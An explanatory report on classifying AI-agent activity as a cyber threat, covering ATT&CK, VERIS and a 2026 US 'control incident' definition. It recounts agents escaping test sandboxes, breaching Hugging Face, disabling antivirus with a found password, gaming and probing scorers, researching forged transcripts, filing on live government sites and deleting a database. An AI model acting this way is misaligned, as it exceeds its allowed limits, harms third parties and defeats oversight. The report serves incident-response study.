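# Classifying AI-agent activity as its own kind of cyber threat

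## How security teams classify attackers and incidents

Security teams classify break-ins and other harmful events on computer systems under shared labels so that people who worked on different cases can compare them. The labels cover what happened, who did it, how they did it and what they damaged. Two of the most widely used schemes date from 2010 and 2013, and both were designed around the idea that people are the attackers and software is their tool. That distinction is harder to apply to AI agents, which are AI models connected to software that lets them take actions, see the results and choose the next step towards a goal. Agents have now carried out large parts of real intrusions, some started by a person and some that nobody told them to carry out. Security organisations disagree about whether such activity needs its own category.

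### One ordinary intrusion

In July 2024 somebody broke into the network of a large US federal agency. *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement* (CISA, 2025) describes what happened. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps other federal agencies with such cases. The intrusion was ordinary and the account mentions no AI, so it makes a good baseline.

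On 11 July the intruders got in through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing map data. The flaw, which had become public on 30 June, let outsiders run commands on a server without logging in. Four days after the break-in, the agency's EDR tool (endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour) raised an alert on that server, but nobody noticed. On 24 July the intruders got into a second GeoServer, and at some point they also moved to a web server and a database server. On 31 July the EDR tool flagged a file named 1.txt on the database server as suspected malware. The security team then contained the server, started an investigation and called in CISA.

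*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, defines an *event* as anything observable on a computer system, such as a login attempt. An *adverse event* is one with bad consequences, whatever the cause, including a power cut. A *cybersecurity incident*, under a definition taken from a 2014 US law, is an event that endangers a system or its data without legal authority, or is about to, whether the threat is to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Breaking the law, security policy or acceptable-use rules also counts, as does an imminent threat of doing so. Someone has to examine an alert and judge whether it meets this definition before it is treated as an incident. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, but all seven of the handbook's examples have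 one as their subject.

A federal agency must notify CISA within an hour of identifying an incident. Under the version of CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* that took effect in 2017, the first notice covers the effect on services, the information lost, the number of systems and users involved and, if known, the attack vector. The agency picks the vector from a short list that includes phishing, lost laptops, "Unknown" and "Other". The agency does not have to say who did it, and CISA's analysts fill in that field.

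Labelling *how* the attackers worked took longer, because it required forensic work on logs and leftover files. CISA matched most of what it found to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of attackers' methods. Breaking in through GeoServer is T1190, "Exploit Public-Facing Application", and guessing passwords by brute force is T1110. Security people call such descriptions TTPs, for tactics, techniques and procedures. CISA also identified the malware and tools by name: China Chopper, a web shell (a small script left on a web server that accepts commands from outside); Stowaway, a proxy tool; and fscan, a network scanner. Anyone could download much of this for free, which is one reason tools alone seldom identify an attacker.

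A threat actor is the person or group that analysts believe is behind an attack, and attribution means identifying that person or group. CISA released its advisory on 23 September 2025, almost fourteen months after the alert. It refers to "cyber threat actors" throughout and names nobody, but defenders could use it without knowing who was responsible. CISA lists internet addresses that the intruders used, and warns readers not to treat activity from those addresses as malicious without evidence that threat actors direct or control them. So "malicious" here means that some person or group is in charge.

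### ATT&CK: a catalogue of behaviour

MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, describes it as a "knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques" grounded in real-world observations. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on it began in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders already inside a network. Its top level is the tactic, which is the reason for an action, such as keeping a foothold. A technique is how the attacker pursues that goal, a sub-technique is a more specific method, and a procedure is the exact way someone did it in a real case. In the GeoServer intrusion, the tactic was Persistence (TA0003), the technique was abuse of a server software component (T1505), the sub-technique was a web shell (T1505.003), and the procedure was putting China Chopper on the agency's servers.

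The current version of ATT&CK, the twentieth, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for ordinary business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Separate entries cover 971 pieces of software and 182 groups, so ATT&CK covers who attacks as well as how, though most people use it for the latter. The tactics run from Reconnaissance to Impact but have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include them all. MITRE's one-line description of every tactic begins with "The adversary is trying to", wording that implies somebody with an aim.

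The top level of the catalogue can change. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April announced the split of one tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. CISA's advisory, which used version 17, therefore lists some of the intruders' behaviour under a tactic that no longer exists. Changes like this create work, and a new category would create a good deal of it, because the rules that trigger alerts also carry ATT&CK labels. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide from the security software maker Elastic, shows customers how to find and relabel the rules they wrote themselves.

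MITRE also runs a sister catalogue called ATLAS, which covers attacks *on* AI systems and so doesn't address the whole problem. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, built exercises from ATLAS, the AI was the target in the first scenarios, where attackers slipped hostile instructions to company chatbots.

### VERIS: a form for counting incidents

ATT&CK describes behaviour in fine detail but is poorly suited to counting thousands of cases. Verizon, the US telecoms company, needed to do that for its annual breach report, so it developed the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which Verizon's *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe* dates to 2010. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* applies VERIS to more than 31,000 incidents. More than 22,000 of these were breaches, in which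 data was confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised.

Each record has four parts, called the four As. The actor is whoever's actions affected the asset. The action is what they did, in one of seven categories: Hacking, Malware, Social, Misuse, Physical, Error and Environmental. The asset is what they did it to, such as a server or a person. The attribute is what the asset lost: confidentiality, integrity or availability. The GeoServer intrusion would probably be recorded as an External actor of unknown variety, Hacking plus Malware, several servers, and a loss of integrity. CISA lists no technique for carrying data away, so on the published evidence the intrusion looks like an incident but not a breach.

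Verizon (2026) sorts actors into External (outside the organisation, 88% of actors in this year's breaches), Internal (employees, contractors, interns and other staff) and Partner (suppliers and other business relations). External also includes "Mother Nature", acts of God and random chance, so a VERIS actor need not be a person. An actor also need not intend harm. In Verizon's *VERIS Actors*, a chapter of the 2024 report, 73% of the breaches with an internal actor were errors. A partner counts as the actor only if it started the incident, not if an attacker merely passed through its systems.

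Usage outside VERIS is narrower. The Open Risk Manual's online reference page *Threat Actor* first defines a threat actor as someone "believed to be operating with malicious intent", then in the next sentence allows that an actor's conduct may be non-malicious or unintentional. People have tolerated this contradiction because it rarely mattered, but it does matter for AI agents.

### Agents, scripts and worms

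In security, the word "agent" has an older meaning, which is a small program that runs on a machine and reports to, or takes commands from, a system elsewhere. CISA had to wait for permission to install its "EDR agents" on the victim's network, and the intruders ran their copy of Stowaway under the file name "agent", but neither was an AI agent.

An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and it produces a request, such as to run a command. The scaffold, which is the code and tools around the model, runs the command and adds the output to the record. The model then uses that output to produce its next request, and the loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it.

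To get 1.txt onto the database server, the intruders tried PowerShell and certutil, two tools that come with Windows, before succeeding with a third, bitsadmin. A fixed script could have made the same attempts only if its author had foreseen the trouble and written in the alternatives. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, needs nobody at the keyboard and may spread much further than its author wanted, but on each new machine it tries only what its code contains. An agent can read an error message and try something that nobody wrote down for it, as the human intruders could. This ability to choose the next step from the result of the last one sets agents apart from worms, which have been fast and run unattended for decades.

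The line between scripts and agents is blurred. A script with enough branches looks adaptive, and an agent whose scaffold permits only three commands is close to a script. Another common case is a person who has a model write malware and then runs it by hand, which involves AI but no attacking agent.

VERIS classifies a worm as an action, under Malware, because it is malicious code, and the actor is whoever released it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, in its mapping between VERIS and ATT&CK, likewise counts behaviour "automated by software/malware" as part of the action. The obvious default is to treat AI agents the same way, which works reasonably well when a criminal has launched the agent.

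Existing classifications lose information about how an attacker joins steps together. ATT&CK's tactics are unordered, and Verizon's notes to version 1.3.2 of VERIS leave recording the sequence of events to a possible version 2.0. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) shows the effect of this gap. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they mapped the activity of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 observed actions fitted somewhere in ATT&CK. The attacker they rated most dangerous, who was behind an espionage campaign labelled GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. This attacker stood out because an agent had strung the techniques together and decided in real time what to do next, and ATT&CK had no identifier for that. The risk score is Anthropic's own, and one of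 its three ingredients is how much the model contributed, so an attacker who hands most of the work to the model will score high partly by construction. However, the absence of identifiers from ATT&CK doesn't depend on the score.

### Why the question came up now

In 2024, Verizon's analysts joked that they would not be adding "Evil AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to the VERIS list of actors, and reported that they had found no trace of generative AI in their incident data. In 2026, Verizon called Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 a "watershed moment", but its analysts judged that AI was mainly automating and scaling methods that defenders already know how to detect. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques observed in the misuse data that Anthropic shared with them were rare.

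This is the most empirical case against a new category, but its data end in February 2026. In July 2026, agents under test attacked real systems, which a tally of criminals' techniques could not have shown. MITRE's October release added AI-enabled techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but no new tactic.

### Three things "a separate category" can mean

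People who argue about a separate category for AI agents are often arguing about different things. Suppose, for example, that the agency in the GeoServer story had run its own AI agent to keep its map servers up to date. The agent lacked a password it needed, so without being told to, it guessed one by brute force and logged in to the database server.

*A new kind of actor* would join External, Internal and Partner on the list of who can be behind an event. No new category is needed when a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps, because the person is the actor. The VERIS rule about partners suggests that an attacker who hijacks somebody else's agent is also the actor. The maintenance agent is harder to classify. It fits the VERIS description of insiders as "trusted and privileged", but VERIS means staff. An analyst could name the employee who deployed the agent as the actor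 and call the event a mistake, or could name the agent itself. The choice matters because motive and attribution depend on the actor field, and people tend to assign blame accordingly.

*A new kind of technique* would add to the catalogue of behaviour without addressing who carried it out. Guessing passwords is T1110 whoever does it, but ATT&CK has no label for an agent's own decision to start guessing. Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories that cut across the existing ones, for behaviour such as picking targets or running a whole chain of steps without a person, and they report that Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. MITRE could agree to all of it without anyone conceding that software can be an actor. In VERIS, by contrast, too many labels could fit the maintenance agent's conduct. Whether it is Hacking (deliberate access beyond what was authorised), Misuse (entrusted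 privileges turned to an unintended purpose) or Error (something done wrongly or inadvertently) depends on what one is prepared to say about an agent's intentions.

*A new kind of incident* would have its own threshold, report and contacts. The maintenance agent broke security policy, so its activity already counts as a cybersecurity incident under NIST's definition. But the usual response may not suit it, because there is no intruder to evict and the agency has to investigate its own software. US guidance from October 2026 defines such a class, the "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence"), in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions break the limits its operator set. An agency could adopt that class and keep using the same ATT&CK identifiers, with a human still listed in the actor field.

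## What counts as an agent acting on its own

The term "SI control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies published it in October, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations over the summer, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

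An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those limits to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An incident does not have to harm outsiders and can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, so an agent that switches off its own logging in a laboratory can qualify.

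### The definition and its footnotes

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. The hypothetical maintenance agent's password guess was uninstructed because nobody told it to guess. Looking up a manual on its own initiative would have been uninstructed too. People use agents because they constantly take steps that nobody listed for them, so the word excludes very little by itself. Whether an uninstructed action is a problem depends mostly on the operator's limits.

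Those limits can be implicit, because no operator writes down everything. In July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". If only written limits counted, the false tip would not clearly have broken any. However, counting implicit limits lets an operator decide after the event what it had forbidden.

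The agencies also define a control near-miss, an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If an agent found an unnoticed route from a test environment to the internet but did not use it, that would be a near-miss. Failed attempts are harder to classify. If the maintenance agent had guessed fifty passwords and all were wrong, it would not have got past the login control, but it would still have broken the agency's policy against guessing passwords. The definition of a control incident lists policies alongside controls, so this looks like an incident, though a company that thinks only of technical barriers would probably call it a near-miss.

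One footnote covers attacks by prompt injection or backdoor. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent will read, such as a web page. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody plants in a model in advance, to appear when a trigger comes up. The agencies count actions that result from either as instructed, so they do not treat them as "the primary cause" of a control incident. Hoefer (2026) defends this distinction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, arguing that only the attacks involve somebody trying to make the system misbehave, even when the headlines look alike.

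Another footnote compares the new class with NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident. The new class is defined by the source of the incident, an AI system, while NIST's definition concerns the system or information at risk. An agent that breaks into another company's server without orders causes both kinds of incident. Hoefer gives an example of a control incident without a conventional intrusion. In a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the State Department's live site and filed there instead. It did so 20 times across May and August, and the department reported no compromise of its systems.

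The agencies' examples of actions outside the cyber domain include moving machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments without permission. They also include exploiting a misconfiguration that a person left behind, which is an odd choice because human intruders routinely do this.

Control incidents overlap with cybersecurity incidents more than the contrast between source and target suggests. NIST's older definition also covers breaches of policy, so an operator whose acceptable-use policy covered its agents could file most control incidents as cybersecurity incidents. The practical benefit of the new class is that it directs investigators to the agent, when they might otherwise spend days looking for an intruder.

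### Earlier ways of drawing the line

In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, had proposed a different division into two categories. In "AI under attack", attackers target the AI itself by stealing a model, poisoning its training data or feeding it hostile inputs. In an "AI-induced incident", the AI's development, use or malfunction causes harm.

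This split is clear enough for attacks on AI, but the AI-induced category is very mixed. It includes both a state using many accounts to orchestrate hacking operations and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its own success. Only the hacking operation has a culprit, so a response team would handle the two quite differently. The October definition covers only the uninstructed cases and drops the requirement of harm.

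In slides for the same workshop, McGregor separated accidents from deliberate misuse and from attacks on AI, and added that misuse becomes a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to serve the request. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice of the workshop report, still groups misuse with malfunction but adds "unintended actions".

Two months before the workshop, the security company Irregular had drawn a line closer to the October one. Its *Emergent Cyber Behavior* distinguishes two risks from a company's own agents. An agent is an *attack vector* when an attacker exploits it, for instance by prompt injection. It is a *threat actor* when it takes significant offensive actions against its owner without direction from its designers or an attacker.

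Irregular tested for the second risk in a fictional company's simulated network. In one scenario, a user asked a research system for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a report that only administrators could open. The system had a lead agent and an analyst agent. No instruction from a person mentioned hacking, but the lead agent's standing instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!", and it kept pressing the analyst to find a way in. The analyst read the wiki software's source code, found a secret key left in it, forged an administrator's login cookie and fetched the report.

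Irregular's term "threat actor" is narrower in one respect than the agencies' "control incident", because it covers only agents that act against their owners, while a control incident may involve an attack on a stranger. Irregular's term is also awkward because it usually implies malicious intent, which the company's experiments don't establish.

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, an update to the networking company's list of AI threats, distinguishes "Goal Hijacking", in which an agent is directed from outside, from "Agentic Autonomy Failures", in which it diverges "without an identifiable external instruction". Goal Hijacking includes prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to drop its safeguards). Cisco divides Agentic Autonomy Failures into Excessive Agency (exceeding the authority the agent was given), Goal Drift (adding to or replacing its goal) and Reward Hacking.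 Its example of Excessive Agency is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and after repeated instructions to change nothing.

Cisco and the US agencies would disagree about some cases. The agencies' wording recognizes instructions only from the operator or an adversary, while Cisco's allows a new direction to come from any user, document or tool response. Suppose the maintenance agent switches off the firewall during an update because an honest but outdated manual recommends it. The manual's author is neither operator nor adversary, so the action is uninstructed on the agencies' wording, but Cisco would probably classify it as outside direction. Cisco's classification seems more useful here, since anyone fixing the problem would start with the manual.

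### Three kinds of agent activity

Neither Irregular's two categories nor the ones NIST set out in May include a separate category for criminals who run their own agents. Sorting agent activity by who directed the harmful action produces three categories.

| Kind | Who directed the harmful action | Control incident? | Earlier labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed agent attack | The operator | No | Raunak and Cihon: AI-induced, misuse. Irregular: not covered. Cisco: Goal Hijacking, if the attacker jailbroke the model | A criminal sets an agent to break into a company |
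| Hijacked agent | An attacker who is not the operator | No, or not as the primary cause | Raunak and Cihon: AI under attack. Irregular: attack vector. Cisco: Goal Hijacking | Hidden text on a web page makes an office assistant send out files |
| Uninstructed agent | Nobody | Yes, if the action is significant and breaks the operator's limits | Raunak and Cihon: AI-induced, malfunction. Irregular: threat actor. Cisco: Agentic Autonomy Failures | The maintenance agent guesses a password |

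AI safety researchers make a similar distinction when they test models. Anthropic (2026) separates "harmful compliance", in which a model follows a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", in which it pursues a goal of its own.

### Hard cases

In October 2026, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist there. They probed for hidden pages, tried an SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web request) and impersonated Epoch staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) counts three events and reports that the agents reached no private data.

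The agencies' wording supports the reading that an order like "never give up" does not authorise everything the agents do. Their definition depends on whether somebody directed the agent to take *the action*, and this order names no action. Reading the order as authorising everything would let any operator escape the definition by giving careless orders.

It is harder to say which of the operator's limits the agents broke. At the start there may have been only an implicit limit against attacking other people's websites. Trajectory then redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they found the live site's address and returned to it twice. These later visits are a much clearer case because the agents bypassed a control the operator had deliberately put in place. This does not excuse the operator, since the agencies' first practice, on technical controls, includes giving agents instructions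 that state the scope and limits of the task.

**A hijacked agent can exceed its orders.** In another of Irregular's scenarios, an attacker who had got into the company's Slack workspace asked a backup agent to download a file that was malware. Windows Defender, the antivirus program, blocked it. The agent tried to switch Defender off but lacked the permissions. It then found an administrator's password in an unrelated script, used it to disable Defender and completed the download. The attacker had asked only for the file. Irregular describes in detail one run in which this happened. It says the agent was likely to refuse once Defender intervened, but does not give a rate.

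Irregular calls this agent a threat actor even though an attacker started the episode, so its example does not fit neatly into its distinction. The agencies' text also leaves unclear whether the agent's action was instructed. The main definition says an instructed action is one that somebody *directed*, and nobody directed the agent to disable Defender. The footnote is broader. It covers actions *resulting from* an injection, which would probably include everything that followed from a hostile request.

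The two actions are best classified separately. The malware request is an attack with a human behind it, and disabling the antivirus is an uninstructed action by the agent. The phrase "primary cause" allows this because it implies that an incident can have other causes. Separate classification is also useful in practice, because if the company only shut the attacker out of Slack, the agent might disable Defender again for the next employee with an urgent request.

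Some of the summer's hacking tests raise a different problem, because the agent had false information about where it was. According to an Anthropic report quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Models then attacked real systems. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the testing failures at frontier labs came from faulty environments, which years-old security standards could have prevented, and not from models outsmarting anyone.

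That is a good explanation of how the agents got out, but it doesn't settle how to classify what they did next. If an agent attacks a real server because everything it has been told implies that the server is simulated, it is close to following orders. If it carries on after seeing clear signs that the server belongs to somebody else, it is exceeding its orders. Investigators would have to read the transcript of each run to tell which happened.

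Suppose a purchasing agent with a company card is told to buy a month's supply of printer paper but buys ten years' supply because the unit price is lower. The card works as intended, and the purchase bypasses no security control and sets off no alarm. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples, so the purchase could still be a control incident because the agent exceeded the limits of its task.

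If an agent places one large order of paper, the finance department can probably handle it as it would an employee's overspending, and the word "significant" should exclude it from the new class. The case for the new class is stronger when the sums are large or the behaviour repeats, because the finance department can cancel an order but may not know why the agent placed it.

**An agent that keeps running after its operator is gone.** An employee may set up an agent and then leave, or a company may fold while its cloud account still has credit. The definition depends on the operator's instructions and limits. The simplest reading is that these stay in force after the operator is gone, so an agent that continues its old job is neglected but still acting under instructions. If it copied itself elsewhere to avoid a shutdown, the copying would be the control incident. The agencies tell developers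 to restrict the channels an agent could use to copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A self-spreading agent is harder to classify. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models, run locally, could power a worm that "adapts its strategy as it spreads". Whoever released such a worm would have directed it, so it would start as a human-directed attack. But its copies could keep choosing targets after that person could no longer stop them. That would be a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but not a control incident if the person had never set any limits for the worm to break. This gap matters less than it might seem, because every break-in by the worm would still be a cybersecurity incident.

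### Whether anyone can establish that an action was uninstructed

To show that nobody instructed an agent, investigators have to rule out an order from the operator, a hostile instruction in something the agent read, and a backdoor in the model. The operator's orders are the easiest to check, if the operator kept them. Checking everything the agent read may take a lot of work, but the material is finite. A backdoor is the hardest to rule out because a planted behaviour can look the same from outside as an accidental quirk of training, and only the planted one counts as an instruction. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns clients that they may struggle to tell malicious activity from unexpected outcomes, to confirm a root cause, or to reproduce the behaviour of a system that can act differently each time.

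The work is expensive even with good access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and used about $400,000 of computing credit. They concluded from the transcripts that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the test's automated scorer worked. They also found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had built working techniques for faking records of their tool use. A transcript is therefore weaker evidence than a log the agent cannot alter.

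Part of this doubt can be answered because the definition doesn't require anyone to establish a motive. Investigators need to know whether somebody gave an order, which they can often determine without settling why the agent acted. Security teams also routinely work with incomplete findings, as with the GeoServer intruders, whom CISA never named. Cisco's phrase "identifiable external instruction" fits this practice better than the agencies' "was not directed", because it lets investigators report that they found no instruction and revise that finding if new evidence appears.

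The reply works only for people who have the records. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agent activity on the public internet, includes an October 2026 report on automated searches of historical newspapers, marked "Model and operator unknown". An outsider may be able to tell that an agent made the requests but can't see its instructions. The owner of an attacked website can report a cybersecurity incident on its own evidence, but generally needs the operator's help to establish that a control incident took place.

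### Whether "significant" leaves too much to the company

The agencies do not define "significant". They name factors that affect severity, such as the actions taken and the impact on systems, but they leave severity scores to future work and ask organisations to set their own criteria. An earlier CISA exercise used a firmer test. According to SecurityWeek, an AI incident had to be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and to require intervention. That wording wouldn't suit control incidents, because an agent may exceed its task without disrupting anything.

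*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that made two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts while looking for public data, one against a US Department of Education site and one against Canada's national library and archives. The agents also probed other government sites aggressively without hacking them, and sometimes broke the sites' usage policies. The researchers found no case in which an agent obtained information that was not already public. A company could plausibly call this activity trivial for that reason, or significant because its agents had tried to hack two governments.

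Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, object that companies now largely decide what to report and when. But a precise threshold can also fail. Fischer and Presta note that US state laws define a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that no breakout has clearly met the definition. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A vague word in voluntary guidance at least lets a company report such a case.

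The near-miss category is the agencies' best protection against under-reporting, because a company that considers an event too small to be an incident can still share it as a warning. But the company also judges whether the risk was "reasonably foreseeable", so one that wants to avoid reporting can decide that the event was neither an incident nor a near miss. Cisco's labelling rules allow less discretion, because restoring a deleted database may remove the label that depends on the outcome but not the record of the authorisation breach. An operator could treat control incidents the same way by logging every broken limit before judging its significance, so that an auditor could see the cases it had dismissed.

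## The July 2026 incidents in which test agents attacked real systems

Two of the summer's attacks, neither of which anyone had asked for, have unusually full public records. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Later that month, an Anthropic model under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

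### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed experiments with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program by using one named flaw. An agent that succeeds obtains a secret string, called a "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking work, to measure their full hacking ability. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

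Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its August technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

OpenAI had given each agent its own sealed environment, which should have prevented them from communicating. But the agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task used it to leave a note asking for help. Others found the note and replied. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some handed out assignments, and some that had nearly used up their budgets ran experiments that could help only other agents and were likely to ruin their own tasks.

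Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, yet the agents spent days trying to defeat it. METR points out that they could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

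The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping that its private datasets held records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed on the internet, and shared them. The attack grew quickly the next day, and about 700 agents eventually joined. According to OpenAI, its agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, read some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

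METR's evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' runs. The analysis also assigned each agent one main motive, which was interest in the scorer for about 60% and in solutions or other runs for about 30%. These figures are uncertain because METR had too little time to check the classifications in detail, and the AI agents that made them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

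OpenAI (2026) had given a simpler account on 21 July, saying the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Its August report still describes agents looking for answers online. The motive matters because stealing an answer spoils one test, while learning how a scorer works could help an agent pass off bad work as good on many tests. METR considers the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

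There is less doubt that agents recognized in their reasoning that they were out of bounds. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often stated that the activity was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Before METR's search, Fortune (2026) had told readers on 29 July that "the AI didn't know it was hacking".

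A few agents held back. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the message board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

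### When each company knew

Some of this behavior began in May, when agents in training started leaving each other notes on the package server. By 26 May, an internal OpenAI team had observed both the notes and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

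The server crashed on 4 July. Investigators found that somebody had taken administrator control of it and created a permanent account, and OpenAI's later inquiry established that agents had done this, starting on 26 June. The company took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board running the next day and soon found another way out. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not known that the first board existed or what it meant.

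Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". So the victim knew within days of the attack that agents had carried it out, but it was wrong about who was behind them. It supposed that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one, and that this attacker "was bound by no usage policy". It reported the case to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presents the incident as a shift from hacking with AI's help to hacking led by AI.

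On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

Attacks on OpenAI itself may have helped the two companies connect their cases sooner. On 19 July, agents in one test took control of the machine that hosted their environment and moved through connected systems. In a separate run, agents on another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, used them to regain administrator rights over the package server, and then took control of a computing cluster. They also changed network settings, which may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #195* (November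 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that five agents changed evaluation settings that day and retrieved private grading code.

According to OpenAI, these events did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack, which was already over, but they triggered the alert that led to its discovery. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced its role the following day. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

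OpenAI knew for more than three weeks that its agents were misbehaving on its own network, but didn't know that they had also broken into someone else's. Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI agent, but spent about a week looking for a person behind it when there wasn't one.

### What to call the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face in effect classified the case as a human-directed agent attack. This reasonable guess led to the right first steps, since locking out an intruder and replacing credentials work the same way whether or not a human is directing the attack. But it also meant that the police looked for a criminal and that nobody had a reason to ask AI companies whether one of their tests had escaped, even though OpenAI could have switched the agents off.

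OpenAI's handling of the events of early July suggests a different label, "compromised server". It fixed the flaws and carried on, as a company would after an ordinary break-in. This dealt with how the agents had got in, but did not account for the likelihood that they would try again.

The agents' takeover of the server on 26 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would have met the US agencies' definition of a control incident, because the agents acted without instructions and against OpenAI's controls. This is a good but limited argument for having the category. The responders on 27 June already knew that agents were responsible, and they let the test continue. Classifying the event as a control incident would have helped only if it had required someone to stop and ask why the agents were doing this.

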